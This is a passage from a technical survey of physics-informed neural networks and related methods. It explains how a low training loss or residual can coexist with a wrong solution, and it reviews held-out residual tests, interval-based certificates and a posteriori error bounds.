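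A mesh can also restore the link between values and slopes. In *Deep Ritz*, Grekas and Makridakis (2024) apply the interpolation that Berrone and colleagues used for the weak form, and compute the energy of the fitted polynomial on a finite element mesh. With nodes at 0, 0.1 and so on, the step becomes a ramp from 0 to 10 across the first cell, and the energy is about $+490$. Because the heat source is constant, the computed value is the exact energy of a genuine candidate, so it can't fall below $-1/6$.

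In *Variational Principles and Machine Learning*, Makridakis (2026) relates this to a general requirement that the computed objective keep the coercivity of the original. An energy is coercive if functions with bounded energy must be bounded. The exact Ritz energy is coercive because a steep slope adds energy wherever it occurs. The midpoint estimate is not, because steps of any height have a negative score. The finite element version is coercive, and Grekas and Makridakis prove that the fitted polynomials converge to the solution if the mesh and the network are refined at compatible rates. The need for a mesh restricts the method to problems with few dimensions.

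Some objectives are unbounded below even when their integrals are computed exactly. The natural energy for the Helmholtz equation, which describes waves of a single frequency, contains the term $\tfrac12(|\nabla v|^2 - k^2|v|^2)$. A large constant $v$ makes this term arbitrarily negative. Makridakis adds a penalty on the equation's residual to obtain a coercive objective.

### Neural wave functions

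Quantum chemistry and physics rely on a famous floor. A wave function $\psi$ assigns a number to every arrangement of a system's particles, and $|\psi|^2$ gives the relative probability of each arrangement. The Hamiltonian $H$ is the operator for total energy. If the possible energies are $E_0\le E_1\le\dots$ and $c_n$ is the amount of the $n$th state in $\psi$, the average energy is

$$E[\psi] = \frac{\int \psi^* H\psi}{\int|\psi|^2} = \frac{\sum_n |c_n|^2E_n}{\sum_n |c_n|^2} \;\ge\; E_0.$$

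The exact energy of a trial wave function is a weighted average of the system's energy levels, so it can't be lower than the ground-state energy $E_0$. This is called the variational principle. *Introduction to the artificial neural network-based variational Monte Carlo method* (2026) states that for a sufficiently large network the minimum is exactly the ground-state energy. That holds for the exact average, but with many particles the integral has too many dimensions to compute on a grid. Variational Monte Carlo instead draws random particle arrangements from $|\psi|^2$ and averages the local energy, $E_L = H\psi/\psi$, over them. The average over a finite sample can be lower than $E_0$.

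*Taming the expressiveness of neural-network wave functions for robust convergence* (Jin, 2026) gives an example with two attracting particles of opposite spin in a two-dimensional trap. In Jin's units, the trap alone gives them an energy of at least 2, and the attraction can lower it by at most 1, so no state has an energy below 1. Jin initialised a transformer network with fairly large random weights and drew 200 sets of 204,800 samples each from its wave function. Some sets gave a negative average energy.

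Jin attributes this to plateaus in the wave function separated by sharp edges. The kinetic energy is low on the plateaus and concentrated at the edges, which samples can miss entirely. The step in the heated-rod example is similar, but here the samples are random and numerous, and Jin's training draws new ones at every iteration. When the samples miss an edge, the gradient points towards a wave function further from the ground state.

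Jin proposes minimising the logarithm of the local energy's variance instead of the energy. With small initial weights, all of Jin's runs found the ground state with either objective. With the large initial weights, only two of ten energy-minimising runs brought the standard deviation of the local energy below 0.1 within 5,000 iterations, and none reached the target of 0.01. Nine of ten log-variance runs reached that target.

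The local energy is constant for any exact state of definite energy, so its variance is zero for those states and positive for all others. A variance estimated from samples can't be negative either. But minimizing the variance doesn't favor the ground state over higher ones, and two of the ten log-variance runs ended in an excited state. With a larger network, ten runs found five different energy levels but missed the ground state. Jin found it only after changing the loss to exclude those five levels. Starting with small weights, or from a simpler approximation such as Hartree–Fock, avoids much of this problem.

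These difficulties long predate neural networks. Bressanini (2026) recounts in *The Forgotten History of Wave Function Variance Optimization* that Arthur Frost proposed in 1942 to minimise the variance of the local energy over a small set of chosen points. Frost saw in the same paper that the local energy could take the same wrong value at all of these points, so a wrong wave function could have zero variance. In the 1960s, Harold Conroy reported that Monte Carlo errors in a standard energy minimisation could push the computed energies below the true ground-state energy.

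The variance also supplies a check on the other side. Bressanini cites a bound that Weinstein derived in 1934: some true energy level lies within one standard deviation $\sigma$ of the average energy. At Jin's target of 0.01, a true level must therefore be within 0.01, though it need not be the lowest. Temple's bound, from 1928, does concern the ground state:

$$E_0 \;\ge\; E[\psi] - \frac{\sigma^2}{E_1-E[\psi]}, \qquad E[\psi]<E_1.$$

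It requires the first excited energy $E_1$, or a safe lower estimate of it. Both bounds also need the exact average and variance, and samples that miss an edge distort those two values.

The variance is particularly hard to estimate for atoms and molecules. Electric forces make the local energy diverge where particles meet, and the probability of a large value $E$ falls off only as $E^{-4}$. *A Variance-Based Convergence Criterion in Neural Variational Monte Carlo for Quantum Systems* (2025) gives the usual standard errors for independent samples. The error of the average depends on the mean of $E^2$, which is finite here, but the error of the variance depends on the mean of $E^4$, which is infinite. A reported variance can therefore look stable until one extreme sample changes it. Bressanini tests objectives that give extreme samples less weight.

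### Minimising a learned energy

An objective can also be wrong because a model learned it from examples. Density functional theory describes electrons by their density $n(x)$, the average number of electrons at each place, and finds the ground state by minimising an energy that depends only on this density. The exact formula for the kinetic part of this energy is unknown in general, which makes it a natural target for machine learning.

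In *Finding Density Functionals with Machine Learning*, Snyder, Rupp and colleagues (2011) trained a model to predict the kinetic energy of up to four non-interacting particles in a one-dimensional box from their density. They used a kernel model, which predicts from a density's similarity to stored examples, and trained it on 100 densities whose kinetic energies they had computed exactly. For one particle, the mean error on new densities was 0.15 kcal/mol, compared with a typical kinetic energy of 3,390 kcal/mol. But when they used the model to find the density by minimising the total energy, the mean error rose to 3.0 kcal/mol and the largest error rose from 3.2 to 46 kcal/mol.

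Minimising the energy requires its derivative with respect to the density, but the learned derivative oscillated wildly, and more training data didn't help. *Understanding Machine-learned Density Functionals* (2014) explains that the training densities vary in only a few of the many possible directions, so they don't determine how the energy changes in the others. Each direction without data adds some error to the derivative, and together these errors lead an unrestricted search away from the training densities.

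In this model, the search could move far from every training example, where the similarity is almost zero and so is the predicted kinetic energy. A particle confined to a single grid cell at the bottom of its potential well has a very large true kinetic energy, but the model's total energy is approximately the potential energy at that point. This total is below the true ground-state energy, which always includes some kinetic energy.

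Snyder and colleagues therefore restricted each step of the search to the five directions in which the 30 nearest training densities varied most. The errors given above for the minimised densities come from this restricted search. With seven or more directions, some searches failed to converge. Even with five, the search ended at slightly different densities depending on where it started, and the density with the lowest energy was not the most accurate.

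They also computed a predictive variance, which grows as a density moves away from the training examples, and it correlated clearly with the error on a second, more varied set of densities. Building in a known part of the kinetic energy and learning only the remainder cut the errors by a factor of two to four for several particles. The known part grows with the steepness of the density, so it would also give the squeezed particle a high energy. Better data alone don't remove the problem. In *Learning Density Functionals from Noisy Quantum Data* (2024), the search sometimes converged to the wrong density even with a model trained on exact data.

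Inverse design has the same risk. An engineer who wants a wing or a material with certain properties searches for it with a fast learned model, called a surrogate, instead of a full simulation. Suppose 1,000 candidate designs are equally good and the surrogate's errors are independent and follow a bell curve. The design with the best prediction will then look better than it is by 3.2 standard deviations of the error, on average, even though the surrogate is unbiased on each design. A search that follows the surrogate's gradient can produce a larger error, because it can leave the region with training data, as the density search did. The average test error is a poor guide to the error at the design the search selects. The engineer can keep the search near the data and penalise uncertain predictions, but the selected design still needs a full simulation.

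### Reading a value against a known bound

A computed energy below the true minimum is certainly wrong, but the function itself may be fine. On the heated rod, the ten-point rule gives the *exact* solution an energy of $-0.1675$, slightly below the true minimum of $-0.1667$. Recomputing the energy on many fresh points, as Lai and colleagues did, usually separates a small, harmless error in the integral from a step in the function between the original points. A computed energy above the true minimum could also be wrong, but its value alone doesn't prove it.

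A solution can also be wrong when its computed energy is above the true minimum, and then there is no impossible value to reveal the error. On the heated rod, a step of height 0.1 has a computed energy of $-0.1$, well above the minimum, but its temperature is wrong almost everywhere. With strong boundary penalties, some of Courte and Zeinhofer's networks learned the zero function. Its energy is exactly zero, and the failure can go unnoticed even without integration error. Taylor and Pardo point out that the true minimum is generally unknown in advance, so a user often can't tell how far above it a result lies.

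When the minimum is known and the integral is accurate, the gap between the computed energy and the minimum measures the error in the solution. For the heated rod, this gap equals half the mean squared error in the slope. An energy of $-0.16$ is only 4% above the minimum of $-1/6$, but the slope is still wrong by 20%.

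## When does a small residual fail to mean a small error?

Many of the wrong solutions so far had a large residual somewhere that the loss did not capture or gave little weight. But a solution can be badly wrong even when the user knows the residual exactly and it is small everywhere, because some equations magnify a small residual into a very large error.

### How the equation magnifies errors

A stability inequality describes the worst case:

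$$\|u_\theta-u\|_X \;\le\; C\,\big(\|r_\theta\|_Y+\|b_\theta\|_Z\big).$$

Here $u$ is the true solution and $b_\theta$ is the mismatch in the initial and boundary conditions. Each $\|\cdot\|$ is a norm, a measure of a function's size, such as its root mean square or its largest absolute value. The same stability constant $C$ must hold for every candidate function, and it may be finite for one choice of norms and infinite for another.

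Take the equation $u'-10u=0$ on $0\le t\le1$ with $u(0)=0$, whose solution is zero. Suppose a network starts at exactly zero but has a residual of 0.001 everywhere. Then

$$u_\theta(t) = \frac{0.001}{10}\big(e^{10t}-1\big),$$

which reaches 2.2 at $t=1$. The mean squared residual is only 0.000001, a fifth of the loss that plain 64-bit PINNs reached when they solved the convection equation.

For a general residual $r$, the network's final value is

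$$u_\theta(1) = e^{10}\,u_\theta(0)+\int_0^1 e^{10(1-s)}\,r(s)\,ds.$$

The equation multiplies errors at the start by about 22,000 and errors near the end by about 1. A mismatch of 0.0001 in the starting value therefore produces the same final error of 2.2 but adds only 0.00000001 to the loss.

With the opposite sign, $u'+10u=0$, errors decay, so the same residual of 0.001 gives a final error of 0.0001. The two networks have identical losses, but one has an error 22,000 times larger than the other.

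A conventional solver's errors grow by the same factor, because the growth comes from the equation. The solver's error at each step and the PINN's residual must both be small enough to keep the final error acceptable after this growth. To keep the final error below 0.01, a constant residual must be below $4.5\times10^{-6}$. If the simulation runs to $t=2$, the residual must be below $2\times10^{-10}$, which means a mean squared residual below about $4\times10^{-20}$.

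### From the training loss to the solution error

Mishra and Molinaro (2020), in *Estimates on the generalization error of Physics Informed Neural Networks*, combine a stability inequality with the error from sampling. For a squared loss with $N$ training points, their bound is

$$\mathcal{E}^* \;\le\; C_{\text{pde}}\,\mathcal{E}_T^* \;+\; C_{\text{pde}}\,C_{\text{quad}}^{1/2}\,N^{-\alpha/2}.$$

As before, $\mathcal{E}^*$ is the solution error, and the training error $\mathcal{E}_T^*$ is the square root of the final training loss. The stability constant $C_{\text{pde}}$ multiplies both terms. The second term comes from quadrature, and $\alpha$ measures how fast the quadrature rule converges. The constant $C_{\text{quad}}$ in this term depends on the trained network, so it can grow with $N$. For the staircase on the rod, the training error is zero, so the second term has to account for the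 whole solution error.

The true solution has zero residual, so stability bounds the solution error by $C_{\text{pde}}$ times the root of the continuous loss. The quadrature rule then relates that loss to the sampled one. This proof applies to any function, not just a trained neural network, so it can't be used to predict whether training will reach a low loss.

When the training points are chosen at random, Mishra and Molinaro replace the sampling term with the gap between the residuals at training points and at fresh points, plus a statistical error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$. This bound applies to the average error over many random training sets, so the error in a single run can exceed it.

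They work out the constants for equations of the form $u_t=\Delta u+f(u)$, which combine diffusion with a reaction. If $f$ changes at most $C_f$ times as fast as $u$, the factor is

$$C_1=\sqrt{T+(1+2C_f)\,T^2e^{(1+2C_f)T}}$$

for a simulation of length $T$. A reaction like $10u$ can justify exponential growth. Pure heat flow can't, yet for $C_f=0$ and $T=10$ the formula gives about 1,480. If the boundary values are exact, a direct calculation for the heat equation gives a factor of about 7. Anyone who wants a guaranteed error bound for a particular network needs much sharper constants than these.

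In their test on the heat equation, the bound was almost 1,000 times larger than the actual error, but as they added boundary points, both fell at the same rate. They also trained networks with 360 combinations of settings and found that the training error and the solution error were strongly correlated. So for an equation that damps errors, a low loss is good evidence of an accurate solution.

Boundary errors enter this bound through a square root, so a boundary error of 0.0001 can count as much as an interior error of 0.01. This suggests giving the boundary term more weight, and the best networks did put relatively little weight on the interior residual.

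The correlation between training error and solution error held within one problem, but it doesn't hold across problems. When Mishra and Molinaro solved the heat equation in 20, 50 and 100 dimensions, the training error fell from 0.0060 to 0.0056 to 0.0035, while the relative solution error rose from 0.79% to 1.5% to 2.6%.

### A shock that breaks the bound

Their tests on Burgers' equation with viscosity $\nu$ are harder to interpret. They used one initial profile that steepens into a shock and another that spreads into a fan. For each viscosity, they report the network with the lowest training error.

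| $\nu\pi$ | Shock: training error | Shock: solution error | Fan: training error | Fan: solution error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0005 | 1.0% | 0.0043 | 2.2% |
| 0.005 | 0.00075 | 1.2% | 0.0034 | 1.8% |
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 11% | 0.00048 | 1.6% |
| 0 | 0.08 | 23% | 0.00033 | 1.2% |

Mishra and Molinaro take this as support for their bound, whose constant grows exponentially with the steepest slope in the solution. At a shock, that slope grows without limit as the viscosity goes to zero. The fan has no such slope, and its error stayed low.

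The bound predicts which problem gets harder, but it is far too large to estimate the actual error. At the highest viscosity, the slope at the shock reaches about 150, so the factor in the bound on the squared error is more than $10^{130}$, yet the network was within 1% of the solution.

The training errors also suggest a simpler explanation, that the networks couldn't make the residual small near a shock. A user would see that in the loss. Between the first row and the last, the training error for the shock rose by a factor of 160 and the solution error by a factor of 23. If growing instability had caused the failure, the solution error should have risen faster than the training error.

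### When the average is the wrong measure

A huge residual in a tiny region may add little to the squared loss, but for some equations it affects the solution everywhere.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is $L^2$ Physics-Informed Loss Always Suitable for Training Physics-Informed Neural Network?*, prove this for a class of Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman (HJB) equations. These come from control problems in which someone steers a randomly disturbed system as cheaply as possible. The unknown $u(x,t)$ is the lowest expected cost from time $t$ onwards if the system is then in state $x$. Their test case is

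$$u_t+\Delta u-\|\nabla u\|^2=0, \qquad u(x,1)=g(x),$$

where $g$ is the cost of ending in state $x$, and $x$ has $n$ components.

They consider losses that average $|r|^p$, with $p=2$ giving the usual squared loss. Larger exponents give more weight to large residuals, and in the limit only the largest one counts. They show that for any $p$ up to $n/4$, where $n$ is the dimension, some equation in the class has candidates with the correct final cost and an arbitrarily small loss that are arbitrarily far from the solution. A small squared loss therefore doesn't guarantee a small error in eight or more dimensions. They also prove that sufficiently large exponents restore stability. For the test case with $n=100$, their conditions require $p\ge50$ for the equation and an exponent above 5,000 for the final cost.

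In the control problem, a large residual in a tiny region can change the solution far outside it. A candidate with a residual of $\delta$ in some region is the exact solution to a different problem, in which the running cost there is lower by $\delta$. In 100 dimensions, a cube a tenth as wide as the domain fills $10^{-100}$ of its volume, so a residual of one million inside it adds only $10^{-88}$ to the mean squared residual. A system that drifted at random would almost never enter the cube, but a controller can steer into it from far away if the reduction in running cost is large enough. That lowers the total cost over a much larger region.

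Wang and colleagues therefore train on points where the residual is large. At each training step, they draw random points and move each one in 20 small steps, each in a direction that increases the squared residual. They then hold the points fixed and update the network to reduce the mean squared residual at those points. They treat the final condition the same way. The table gives relative errors, first for the values of $u$ alone and then for its values and gradient together.

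| Training method | 100 dimensions | With gradient | 250 dimensions | With gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PINN | 3.47% | 11.31% | 6.74% | 17.51% |
| Curriculum | 3.40% | 9.53% | 6.72% | 17.52% |
| Worst-point training | 0.27% | 2.22% | 0.95% | 4.38% |

The gradient matters in practice because it determines how to steer. The curriculum method, which had worked for the convection equation, hardly helped here, so making optimisation easier doesn't seem to be enough. The comparison isn't quite fair, though. All methods had the same number of training steps, but each step of Wang and colleagues' method included 20 extra rounds of gradient calculations.

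Raising the exponent directly didn't work. In 100 dimensions, the error was 2.42% with $p=4$, 54% with $p=8$ and 113% with $p=16$. The theory guarantees a good solution if the loss with a large exponent is small, but the optimiser couldn't make that loss small. Worst-point training is also sensitive to its settings. With steps four times as long, its error was 8.8%, worse than the ordinary PINN's.

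The search is also local. It starts from 100 random points per step in 100 dimensions, so it could easily miss a tiny region like the cube. The experiment shows that the method finds better solutions on this problem, but it can't confirm that the largest residual is small.

### A joint between two materials

In the next example, a network makes the loss almost zero by solving a different equation. Luo and Zhou (2023), in *On Residual Minimization for PDEs*, study equations whose coefficients jump. Their one-dimensional case can describe a rod made of two materials, with both ends at temperature zero:

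$$-(A\,u')'=f \quad(-1<x<1), \qquad u(-1)=u(1)=0.$$

The conductivity $A$ is $\tfrac12$ on the left half and 1 on the right. The source $f$ is 0 on the left and $-2$ on the right, so it cools the right half evenly. Heat can't appear or vanish at the joint, so the flow $A\,u'$ must be the same on both sides. The slope therefore changes there from $-\tfrac23$ to $-\tfrac13$. The temperature at the joint is $-\tfrac23$.

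By the product rule, $(A\,u')'=A\,u''+A'u'$. The conductivity is constant on each side, so $A'$ is zero everywhere except at the joint, where it is an infinitely narrow spike. Random training points have no chance of landing exactly there. The loss is then the same as for the modified equation

$$-A\,u''=f,$$

which no longer requires the heat flow to match. Its solution has a continuous slope of $-\tfrac12$ at the joint, and a temperature of $-\tfrac12$ instead of $-\tfrac23$. The heat flow now jumps by $\tfrac14$. This is the correct temperature for a rod with a small heater at the joint, one that replaces an eighth of the heat removed from the right half.

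Luo and Zhou trained a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons on 1,000 points. The loss fell to between 0.00001 and 0.000001. The network's output differed from the true solution by up to 0.165, about 24% of the true solution's maximum, but it differed from the modified solution by at most 0.003.

The correct solution also has zero residual at every training point, but a smooth network can't represent its kink exactly and has to bend over some width $w$. This bend adds at least about $1/(36w)$ to the continuous loss, which is 1.4 for a width of 0.02. The modified solution needs no bend. In the staircase example, the wrong function had to bend sharply between training points, but here the correct one does, so adding points favors the modified solution even more.

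The bias can be much larger than 24%. The left half has no heat source, so its modified equation is $A\,u''=0$, whose solutions don't depend on the value of $A$. With a left-hand conductivity of 100, the correct temperature at the joint is about $-0.01$, but the modified equation still gives $-0.5$.

In one dimension, the true and modified solutions agree only if no heat crosses the joint. Luo and Zhou prove that in the general case the two solutions differ for almost every source $f$, and that the relative difference can be arbitrarily large. Their theorems are about the exact solutions and don't prove that a trained network ends up near the modified one. This is a hypothesis, which the rod experiment supports well.

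A weak form can detect the false heater because it doesn't differentiate $A$. For a tent-shaped test function with height 1 at the joint, the error in the weak equation is $\tfrac14$ for the modified solution and zero for the correct one. One could also train a separate network for each material and penalise any mismatch in temperature and heat flow at the joint.

### When derivatives escape control

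A jump isn't necessary for the continuous loss to be misleading. Park, Song and Kang (2024), in *Beyond Derivative Pathology of PINNs*, construct candidates whose loss tends to zero while the candidates approach a function that doesn't solve the problem. In one dimension, their equation becomes

$$(1-|x|)^2\,u''=0 \quad(-1<x<1), \qquad u(-1)=u(1)=0,$$

and the solution is zero. The wrong candidates are 1 almost everywhere and drop to zero within a distance $1/n$ of each end:

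$$u_n(x)=\begin{cases}1 & |x|\le 1-\tfrac1n,\\ 1-s^3 & |x|>1-\tfrac1n,\end{cases}\qquad s=n\Big(|x|-1+\frac1n\Big).$$

Both boundary conditions hold exactly. During the drop, $u''$ is of size $n^2$, but the factor $(1-|x|)^2$ is at most $1/n^2$, so the residual doesn't grow as $n$ increases. The mean squared residual is about $0.34/n$. With $n=1000$ it is 0.00034, yet the candidate is wrong by 1 on 99.9% of the domain. The slope at the ends is $3n$, so it grows without limit as the loss falls.

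This equation has no finite stability constant in the norms of the ordinary loss. It is a special case, however, because the coefficient of $u''$ vanishes at the boundary, much as the factor $x$ vanished in the earlier example $x\,u'=0$. Park and colleagues' conclusion that the basic premise of PINNs is invalid is too broad, because they cite proofs that a vanishing loss leads to the correct solution for several classes of equations, including a form of Burgers' equation.

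As a remedy, Park and colleagues propose training a second output, $V$, to represent the gradient of $u$. The loss penalises the difference between $V$ and the actual gradient, and uses $V$ in the equation in place of first derivatives of $u$. They prove that if this loss tends to zero and $V$ converges, then $u$ converges to a solution of the original second-order linear equation. In the example above, $V$ would have to follow a slope that grows without limit, so it couldn't converge. Users can therefore monitor whether $V$ converges, but the theorem assumes that it does and doesn't show that training will achieve it. Park and colleagues give no experiments, and they warn that the extra variable could create new local minima.

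The proof also requires coefficients with a weak derivative, which excludes the two-material rod. A second output that represents the heat flow $A\,u'$ instead of the slope would suit that problem better, because the heat flow is continuous at the joint.

### Accurate values with inaccurate derivatives

A network can also be close to the solution and still have a large residual. Koyamada (2026), in *A derivative-fidelity failure mode in physics-informed neural networks*, trained small networks to match the values of $\sin x$ and $e^x$, then compared their second derivatives with the exact ones. With 128 training points for $e^x$ on $[-2,2]$, the root-mean-square error was 0.005 in the values and 0.85 in the second derivative. The largest error in the second derivative was 6.9, while the exact second derivative never exceeds 7.4 on this interval. With 256 points, the values were more accurate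 but the second derivative was less accurate.

Differentiation magnifies fine detail. A ripple $\varepsilon\sin kx$ has a second derivative of size $\varepsilon k^2$, so with $\varepsilon=0.005$ and $k=13$, an error of 0.005 in the values becomes an error of about 0.85 in the second derivative. In Koyamada's test, the largest errors were near the right-hand end, where the curve is steepest.

These networks had no equation in their loss. Since $e^x$ satisfies $u''=u$, the bad second derivative would have produced a large residual in a PINN for that equation, and the PINN would have been trained to reduce it. Automatic differentiation measured the network's derivative correctly, so the residual is not unreliable in the way Koyamada suggests. The result matters more when someone uses the residual to check a model trained on data, because a large residual there doesn't prove that the values are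 wrong.

*Comparison of Trefftz-Based PINNs and Standard PINNs Focusing on Structure Preservation* (Koyamada and Ohtani, 2026) uses the term "residual hallucination" for networks that have a small residual but a physically wrong solution. Its first example is steady heat conduction, $\Delta u=0$, where a PINN's residual was close to zero but its temperatures were far from correct. This equation is very stable. On a unit square, the error at any point is at most the largest boundary error plus an eighth of the largest residual. If the residual was close to zero everywhere, the boundary temperatures must have been wrong, and that error would show up in the boundary term of the loss.

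They attribute such failures partly to the universal approximation theorem, which guarantees that networks can match a function's values but gives no guarantee for its derivatives. Koyamada's other paper acknowledges that later theorems also cover derivatives, for suitable networks and smooth functions. The limitation in these tests comes from what the networks were trained to match.

Their second, more useful example concerns the magnetic field in a fusion device, which is the gradient of a potential that satisfies $\Delta\Phi=0$. They compared a standard PINN with a Trefftz-PINN, which adds a small network to a sum of functions that satisfy the equation exactly. Both had a similar mean squared error, but in the plots, the standard PINN's field lines crossed the magnetic surfaces that should have confined them, while the Trefftz-PINN's lines stayed on the surfaces.

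This study is small and relies mainly on pictures, and the Trefftz-PINN had an advantage because the reference field was an exact solution of the same equation. The result is still plausible, because a field line follows the gradient of the potential over a long distance and small errors in direction can add up until the line leaves its surface. A small average error in the potential therefore doesn't guarantee accurate field lines, and an engineer who needs them should measure their error directly.

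## What do residual tests catch, and what do they miss?

Training lowers the residual at the collocation points, so the residual there is a poor guide to its size elsewhere. The remedy that takes the least computation is to evaluate the residual at other points. Stronger tests bound the residual over the whole domain or use it to bound the solution's error, but they take more computation and work for fewer equations.

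### Fresh points

A held-out residual test takes a few lines of code:

1. Freeze the trained network and draw new random points in the interior, on the boundary and at the starting time.
2. For each group, compute the mean squared mismatch and the largest one, and compare the means with their values at the training points.
3. Repeat with ten times as many points. If the largest value keeps growing, note where it occurs and sample more densely there.

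A mean residual much higher on held-out points than on training points suggests overfitting, as in the convection runs with 400 interior points. The staircase on the rod would fail this test at almost any fresh point. Test points stop being independent once they influence training, so a user who adds those with the largest residuals to the training set needs a new test set.

Random points can still miss a small region. If the residual is large on a fraction $p$ of the domain, $N$ uniform points all miss it with probability

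$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}.$$

If a bad region fills 0.1% of the domain, 1,000 random points will all miss it about 37% of the time, and 5,000 points will all miss it about 0.7% of the time. A 95% chance of at least one hit in a region that fills a fraction $p$ of the domain takes about $3/p$ points, or three million when $p$ is one millionth.

Large samples are quick to test because the network needs no further training. *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Eiras, Bibi and colleagues, 2023) reports that testing a million points on Burgers' equation took 0.21 seconds. The paper also examines a published network for the diffusion–sorption equation, which describes how a contaminant spreads through groundwater. The largest squared residual was 0.0011 among 10,000 random points, but 21.09 among a million. A bad region filling a hundred-thousandth of the domain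 would explain both numbers, since 10,000 points would miss it 90% of the time and a million almost never would. Such a region would add only about 0.0002 to the mean squared residual, so the largest value is worth reporting too.

Eiras and colleagues conclude that this network failed to learn the solution. The failure may be partly due to the problem itself, because a boundary value of 1 meets an initial value of 0 in one corner, where any smooth network has to change abruptly.

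Testing the residual at fresh random points misses any fault that occupies no volume, however many points are used. The rod made of two materials went wrong only at the joint, and the three-neuron hat only at its kinks, so both would pass. Fresh points also don't help when the residual is small everywhere but the equation turns it into a large error in the solution.

### Guaranteed bounds on the residual

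Interval arithmetic can bound a function between sample points by replacing each number with a range that must contain it. For $x(1-x)$ with $x$ between 0 and 1, both factors lie between 0 and 1, so the product does too. The true maximum is 0.25, and the bound of 1 is loose because the calculation ignores that one factor shrinks as the other grows. Splitting the interval into ten equal pieces and bounding each separately lowers the bound to 0.30, and a hundred pieces lower it to 0.255.

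*Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) tests a small PINN on a problem whose exact solution is $\sin(\pi x)$. The root mean square residual at its 50 training points was about 0.019. To avoid missing larger residuals between those points, the tutorial divides the interval into 10,000 pieces and computes a range for the residual on each.

Plain intervals become looser with every layer of a network. Eiras and colleagues use straight lines instead, in a method called ∂-CROWN. It extends CROWN, a technique for verifying image classifiers, and works on one box of places and times at a time:

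1. CROWN finds linear functions of $x$ and $t$ that lie above and below the input $y^{(k)}$ to each layer's activation function $\sigma$.
2. The chain rule gives the derivative of each layer's output $z^{(k)}$ from that of the layer before, where $W^{(k)}$ are the weights:

$$\frac{\partial z^{(k)}}{\partial x}=\operatorname{diag}\!\big[\sigma'(y^{(k)})\big]\,W^{(k)}\,\frac{\partial z^{(k-1)}}{\partial x}.$$

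The method encloses $\sigma'$ between two straight lines over the range of $y^{(k)}$, and does the same with $\sigma''$ for second derivatives. Products such as $u\,u_x$ also need linear bounds. If $a\le a^U$ and $b\ge b^L$, then $(a^U-a)(b-b^L)\ge0$, which rearranges to $ab\le a^U b+b^L a-a^U b^L$. The whole residual then lies between two linear functions, and a linear function takes its largest and smallest values at the corners of the box.

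These bounds are too loose to be useful for a large box, so the method keeps splitting the box with the biggest gap between the guaranteed bound and the sampled extremes. The table shows the results, as squared residuals, for four networks after two million splits each.

| Equation | Largest of 10,000 samples | Largest of a million | Guaranteed bound | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 0.0012 | 0.018 | 0.103 | 3 days |
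| Schrödinger | 0.00073 | 0.00077 | 0.0056 | 14 days |
| Allen–Cahn | 10.74 | 10.76 | 10.84 | 8 days |
| Diffusion–sorption | 0.0011 | 21.09 | 21.34 | 28 days |

The run times are for a laptop, and training the Burgers network had taken 13 minutes. For the two networks with large residuals, the bound is within about 1% of the sampled maximum, but sampling a million points had already revealed the problem. The guarantee is more valuable for the other two networks, where the bound is six or seven times the sampled maximum. The bound also tightens slowly. After 10,000 seconds, it was still 13 for Burgers' equation, more than 700 times the sampled maximum, though two older methods gave even looser bounds of 178 and 2,780 in the same time. Bounding the initial and boundary errors was much faster, usually taking minutes.

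A network's training affects how easy it is to certify. When Eiras and colleagues trained the Burgers network on points where the residual was especially large, its guaranteed bound fell from 0.103 to 0.024.

Later work broadens the approach. *TorchLean* (2026) states the residual certificate as a theorem in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators* (2026) bounds residuals for neural operators, which take a function, such as a heat source, as input and return a solution without further training. The method supports derivatives up to fourth order, but each certificate covers only one input.

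Eiras and colleagues state that their framework gives no formal guarantee about the solution error, but they find that larger residuals tend to accompany larger solution errors. The largest solution errors were 0.0038 for Burgers and 0.00007 for Schrödinger, but 0.86 for Allen–Cahn and 0.99 for diffusion–sorption. Four networks for four equations are weak evidence for a general rule, and the residual bounds in that comparison are actually the largest values found by sampling.

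### From the residual to the solution error

An a posteriori error bound is a guaranteed upper limit on the error, computed from the finished approximation without knowing the true solution. Computing it requires the stability constant, or equivalent knowledge of how the equation magnifies errors.

Hillebrecht and Unger (2022), in *Certified machine learning*, derive such a bound for linear equations that evolve in time. If the network satisfies the boundary conditions exactly, then

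$$\|u_\theta(t)-u(t)\|\;\le\;Me^{\omega t}\zeta_0+\int_0^t Me^{\omega(t-s)}\,\zeta(s)\,ds.$$

Here $\zeta_0$ bounds the initial error, and $\zeta(s)$ bounds the size of the residual at time $s$. The constants $M$ and $\omega$ limit how much a disturbance can grow. Soft boundary conditions add another term, which is a third of the boundary error in the paper's heat-equation example.

For $u'-10u=0$, the constants are $M=1$ and $\omega=10$. A constant residual of 0.001 then gives a bound of 2.2 at $t=1$, which equals the error. If the residual is $0.001\cos(100t)$, its positive and negative parts largely cancel and the error is only 0.022, but the bound is still 2.2 if the user knows only that the residual never exceeds 0.001 in size.

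The integral over time must also be reliable. Hillebrecht and Unger account for its numerical error with a term that requires a bound on the second derivative of $e^{-\omega s}\zeta(s)$. *Trustworthy AI in numerics* (2025) notes that this step rests on assumptions and offers rigorous methods for integrating networks and their derivatives.

For steady problems, Ernst, Rekatsinas and Urban (2025), in *A posteriori certification of PDE approximations with particular application to neural networks*, bound the error from both sides. They measure the residual by its effect on test functions rather than its size at points. For a rod with conductivity $A$ and both ends at temperature zero, this measure is

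$$\|r\|_*=\sup_v\frac{|r(v)|}{\|v'\|}, \qquad r(v)=\int \big(f\,v-A\,u_\theta'\,v'\big)\,dx,$$

where $v$ is zero at both ends and $\|v'\|$ is the square root of $\int v'^2dx$. The error in the slope then satisfies

$$\frac{\|r\|_*}{A_{\max}}\;\le\;\|u'-u_\theta'\|\;\le\;\frac{\|r\|_*}{A_{\min}}.$$

The rod made of two materials shows how much this improves on sampling. In the modified solution that Luo and Zhou's network learned, the heat flow jumps by $\tfrac14$ at the joint, so $r(v)=-\tfrac14v(0)$. The test function that maximizes $|r(v)|/\|v'\|$ is a tent with height 1 at the joint and slopes of $\pm1$. It has $\|v'\|=\sqrt2$, so $\|r\|_*=0.177$. With conductivities of $\tfrac12$ and 1, the error must lie between 0.177 and 0.354, and the actual error is 0.236.

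In two or three dimensions, finding the worst test function means solving an auxiliary equation. For Poisson's equation, the auxiliary solution is the error, so computing the bound exactly would be as hard as solving the original problem with a classical method. Ernst and colleagues reduce the computation by placing a complicated domain inside a simple one, such as a square, for which fast solvers exist. A penalty stops the auxiliary solution from varying outside the original domain.

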